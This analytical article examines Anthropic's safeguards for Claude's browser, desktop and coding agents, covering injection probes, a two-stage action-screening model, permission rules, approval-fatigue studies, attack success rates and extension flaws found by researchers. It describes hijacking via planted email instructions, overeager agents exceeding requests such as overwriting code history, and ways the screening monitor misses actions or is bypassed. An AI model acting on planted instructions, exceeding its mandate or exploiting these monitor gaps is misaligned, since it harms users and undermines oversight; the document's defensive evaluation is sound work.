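1. Claude opens the email. A detector that Anthropic calls a probe scans the text for planted instructions. If it finds something, it adds a warning, and Claude may check with the user before going on.
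2. Claude follows the instruction anyway and proposes to type the stranger's address into a forwarding form.
3. The screening model compares this with the user's request, which was for draft replies.
4. If the model sees no problem, the action runs and the user gets no question. If it blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user.
5. If Claude keeps running into blocks, it goes back to asking about every step. In Claude Code this happens after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

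In Claude Code, the screening model receives the user's messages and the commands Claude is about to run. Anthropic removes the files and web pages Claude has read so that text planted there can't reach the screening model. It also removes Claude's explanations, because a hijacked or overeager agent could claim that the user had already agreed. In tests, the model was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request if this material was left in. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the model missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

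Anthropic says that in Chrome the check can also see the latest screenshot, and that the company can keep a copy. The model presumably needs the screenshot to tell what a click at given coordinates would do. But the screenshot may show text written by an attacker, so the Chrome version is less isolated from such text than the one in Claude Code, and less than the vetoing model in Google's Chrome agent, which receives no unfiltered web content.

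The screening in Claude Code has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

These false alarms disrupt users less than Operator's did. Operator's injection monitor paused the task until the user responded, whereas Claude usually tries another approach when an action is wrongly blocked. If errors are independent, a session with 200 screened actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, but the user may never notice it. Anthropic can therefore make the filter stricter than users would tolerate if they had to answer a question at every alarm.

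### What changed from the 2025 rules

Anthropic relaxed one of its firmest limits from 2025 and tightened others.

| Action | Rule in 2025 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a financial site | Blocked at launch | Needs the user's permission |
| Making a purchase | Needed confirmation | Prohibited |
| Creating an account | Needed confirmation | Prohibited |
| Permanently deleting emails or files | Barred on one list, allowed with permission on another | Prohibited in Chrome |
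| Entering sensitive information | Contradictory | Still contradictory |
| Trading shares | Barred | Barred |

Anthropic no longer blocks Claude from financial sites, so a user can let it open a bank's website, where a hijacked agent could read balances and account numbers. Anthropic still strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts, and recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking. It doesn't explain why it replaced the block with a permission. One possible reason is that the block was too broad, since it could have kept Claude from opening a page comparing mortgage rates.

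The ban on purchases would prevent Claude from ordering the kettle at all, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of Anthropic's guidance. *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users to switch to manual approval when mistakes would be hard to undo, "like sending messages or making purchases", and that they are responsible for any purchases Claude makes. The Chrome panel is a Cowork session, so a user could reasonably expect Claude either to refuse or to ask at checkout.

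Anthropic's guides are still inconsistent about entering sensitive information, much as they were in December 2025. One lists it as an action that needs permission, and another lists it as prohibited. Sending an email is still not on the list of actions that always need permission, and in automatic mode Claude can send one without asking if it seems to fit the request.

### Control of the desktop

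Cowork can also act as a computer-use agent, operating desktop applications through the screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes this as a last resort, after Claude has looked for a connector to the service it needs and then tried a browser.

The main confirmation here is Claude's request for permission before it uses each application. Anthropic blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, and users can block others. On recent Macs, Claude works in background windows and asks for permission the first time in a session that a task needs the full screen.

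When a user approves an app for one task, Claude can also do other things in it. Approving a mail program so that Claude can find an invoice, for example, also gives it access to the send button. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, changing or deleting files and handling sensitive data, but warns that Claude may occasionally do these things anyway. Claude can also open apps the user hasn't approved. If it clicks a link in an approved mail program, for instance, the link can open in Chrome without permission for Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the page from loading.

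Claude has to ask before permanently deleting a file with Cowork's own file tools. That protection doesn't cover computer use, so if Claude opens the file manager on screen and empties the trash there, the user may not be asked, even though this also deletes the files permanently.

It is also unclear how far automatic approval covers the desktop. Anthropic says that in this mode Claude reviews each action before it runs, but also that computer use lacks "the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". Its description of the desktop safeguards mentions scanning for prompt injection and permission for each app, but does not mention checking individual clicks against the user's request.

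If a user has set a connector's tool to "Always allow", Cowork doesn't screen the tool's actions unless the connector's developer has marked it as destructive. When a programmer enters automatic mode, Claude Code is stricter about earlier permissions. It sets aside rules that would let almost any command run, because those commands would otherwise skip the screening.

### Anthropic's case for asking less

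Anthropic bases its case for automatic approval on approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, but most of those requests are probably harmless. The company earlier reported a slightly lower rate of 93%.

The coding study provides better evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command. Paid testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the screening model blocked 89% of the same commands.

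The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though testers with longer sessions may also have differed in other ways. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early in a session people missed about five in six. On these figures, asking less often would help somewhat, but people would still miss most dangerous commands.

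Asking users to approve a plan may be a more effective check than asking them to approve each action. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual requests. Programmers may reject a plan because they dislike the proposed code, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does suggest that they read plans. It is odd, then, that Anthropic dropped the plan from the newer Chrome panel, where manual approval now consists of individual requests, which people tend to approve with little scrutiny.

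Anthropic also points out that many programmers had already turned off permission questions, so automatic approval adds a check where they had none. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands.

Results from real use are harder to interpret. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But users chose their own mode, and a careful programmer might choose manual approval because the work is risky. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

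All of this evidence comes from programmers or from testers doing programming tasks. Anthropic's posts on automatic approval give no approval rate for Claude in Chrome. Browser users may find approval prompts easier to understand, but a single online form can require 20 clicks, and approving each one would be tedious.

There is little evidence on how people supervise browser agents. The study of manipulative website design didn't measure how many bad requests its participants approved, and Liao and colleagues used a simulated user in their experiment with Operator. Neither can replace a study of what people approve when their own accounts and money are at stake.

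### What the screening misses

The strongest evidence against automatic approval comes from Anthropic's own tests. The company collected 52 real cases in which Claude had done, or tried to do, more than an employee wanted. The full two-stage check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6%, so the second stage, which reduces false alarms, also lets more dangerous actions through.

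In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic instructs the model to treat anything Claude chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, but the model still has to decide what a vague request covers.

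When an instruction is unclear, an agent that requires confirmation asks the user before acting. Automatic approval has to infer the answer from what the user typed earlier, often before they knew the question would come up. Instructions for browser tasks are often vague. Someone who asks Claude to "sort out" a hotel booking may want it to change the dates, or only to find out whether that is possible.

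The check has improved since those first tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the check against the ones that worked. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in normal use.

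When the screening misses a harmful action, the user isn't asked to approve it and may not find out until after it has caused damage. A user in manual mode may approve the same action without thinking, but has a chance to notice it first.

In the tester study, people blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the screening model allowed. Requiring approval from both the model and a person would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did even worse on the commands the model missed than on the other dangerous commands.

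Anthropic advises using manual approval when the stakes are high, but it describes the action screening as part of automatic mode. A user who switches may therefore lose a check that caught 89% of dangerous commands and have to rely on their own attention. The advice makes sense if people examine a payment much more carefully than a paid tester examines the fiftieth command of the day. They may well do so, but the study doesn't show it. Keeping the screening on and also asking the user to confirm the few most important actions would avoid this tradeoff. Claude in Chrome partly does this, since in every mode it is supposed to ask before entering sensitive information.

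Users also have little say in how the screening works. Programmers can read and edit Claude Code's rules, for instance to add a trusted server. According to Anthropic's guide for Chrome, ordinary users can choose a mode and control site permissions. Automatic approval in Chrome also uses more of the user's limit than the other modes, because a model reviews each action.

### Attack success rates in 2026

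Anthropic published its most recent rates with and without safeguards in its announcement of the general release of Claude in Chrome. It used attacks from professional testers and counted only those that reached the model. The table adds two other published results for the older Opus 4.8.

| Model and test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, professional attacks | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the strongest safeguards of November 2025 |
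| Opus 5, professional attacks | 3.8% | 0% |
| Fable 5, professional attacks | Not given | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8, tests in its system card | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8, internal tests cited on the help page | Not given | Under 0.08% |

The 31.5% and 0.5% figures come from the May 2026 system card, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. They apply to Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. With thinking off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

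The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5, released in July, in 129 browser scenarios. Even if every scenario was an independent trial, this result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

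Anthropic says in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, that the model is similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test covered, but more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. These results don't cover the newer Mythos 5.2, whose system card thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

These numbers can't be read as a trend, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate for that model with its improved safeguards, compared with 16.7% on the later professional attacks. The model was the same, but the later attacks were stronger, and Anthropic had also turned on extended thinking and replaced the model that graded the results.

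The help page's figure is easy to misread in the same way. Opus 4.8's 0.08% and Fable 5's 0.3% were measured against different attacks, so they don't show that the newer model was nearly four times as vulnerable. The 0.08% isn't comparable with Opus 4.8's own 0.5% either.

Attack success rates also depend on which attacks are counted. Suppose testers plant 100 attacks, Claude comes across 50 of them, and five succeed. The rate is 5% of all attacks, or 10% of those that reached the model. Anthropic notes that fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the other models because of how it went about its tasks.

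Comparisons within one test are more reliable. The success rate of the professional attacks against Opus 5 fell from 3.8% to 0% once Anthropic added both the probes and the action screening. Anthropic doesn't report the effect of each separately for that model. The November 2025 probes had made little difference to Opus 4.5, so the screening may account for much of the drop, but Anthropic has improved the probes since then.

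These attack rates look much better than the results on dangerous commands, possibly because the attacks involve actions that don't fit the user's request, such as forwarding private mail to a stranger when the user asked for draft replies. An overeager action usually does fit the request but goes too far. The screening therefore seems better suited to catching attacks that change the agent's goal than ordinary mistakes, whereas OpenAI found the reverse with Operator's confirmations.

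### Flaws in the extension

A screening model can also fail because of errors in the software around it, and researchers found two serious ones in the Chrome extension in 2026. TechRadar's *No clicks, no permission prompts* reports that Koi Security found a web page could insert instructions into the extension without the user clicking anything, and that Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.41. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* describes LayerX's finding that any other extension in the browser could give Claude commands. According to The Hacker News (2026), LayerX found that Anthropic's first fix for that flaw was incomplete.

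Manual approval apparently did not reliably stop either attack. CyberScoop reported that LayerX researcher Aviad Gispan said he could evade user confirmation. Experts said Koi's attack needed no permission prompts, though TechRadar didn't specify in its summary which mode the user was in.

Flaws of this kind are a particular problem for automatic approval because the screening model judges an action by comparing it with the user's request. If an attacker can submit a request that the extension accepts as the user's own, a harmful action may match it perfectly. Asking the user to confirm could still help, because they would know they hadn't made the request, provided that the attacker's software can't answer the prompt.

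### Similar modes in other products

Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, has a close counterpart called Auto-review, a mode in which a model checks actions in the user's place. Among the browser products, the nearest equivalents apart from OpenAI's "Auto approve" for websites are Google's vetoing model and Comet's ongoing permission. Google's model checks each action, but it works alongside the usual confirmations and isn't a mode users select to replace them. Comet's ongoing permission reduces the number of questions, but there is no published description of a model that takes over the user's role.

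Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code's automatic mode with Auto-review. The testers gave both agents the same browser tools and ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. They didn't test either company's Chrome extension.

| Agent | No approvals | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with three recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

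Automatic approval cut the number of successful attacks on Codex from 137 to 42. Almost no attacks on Claude succeeded even without it. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the perfect score with automatic approval is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the screening's effectiveness. The test used the versions available on 17 July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.
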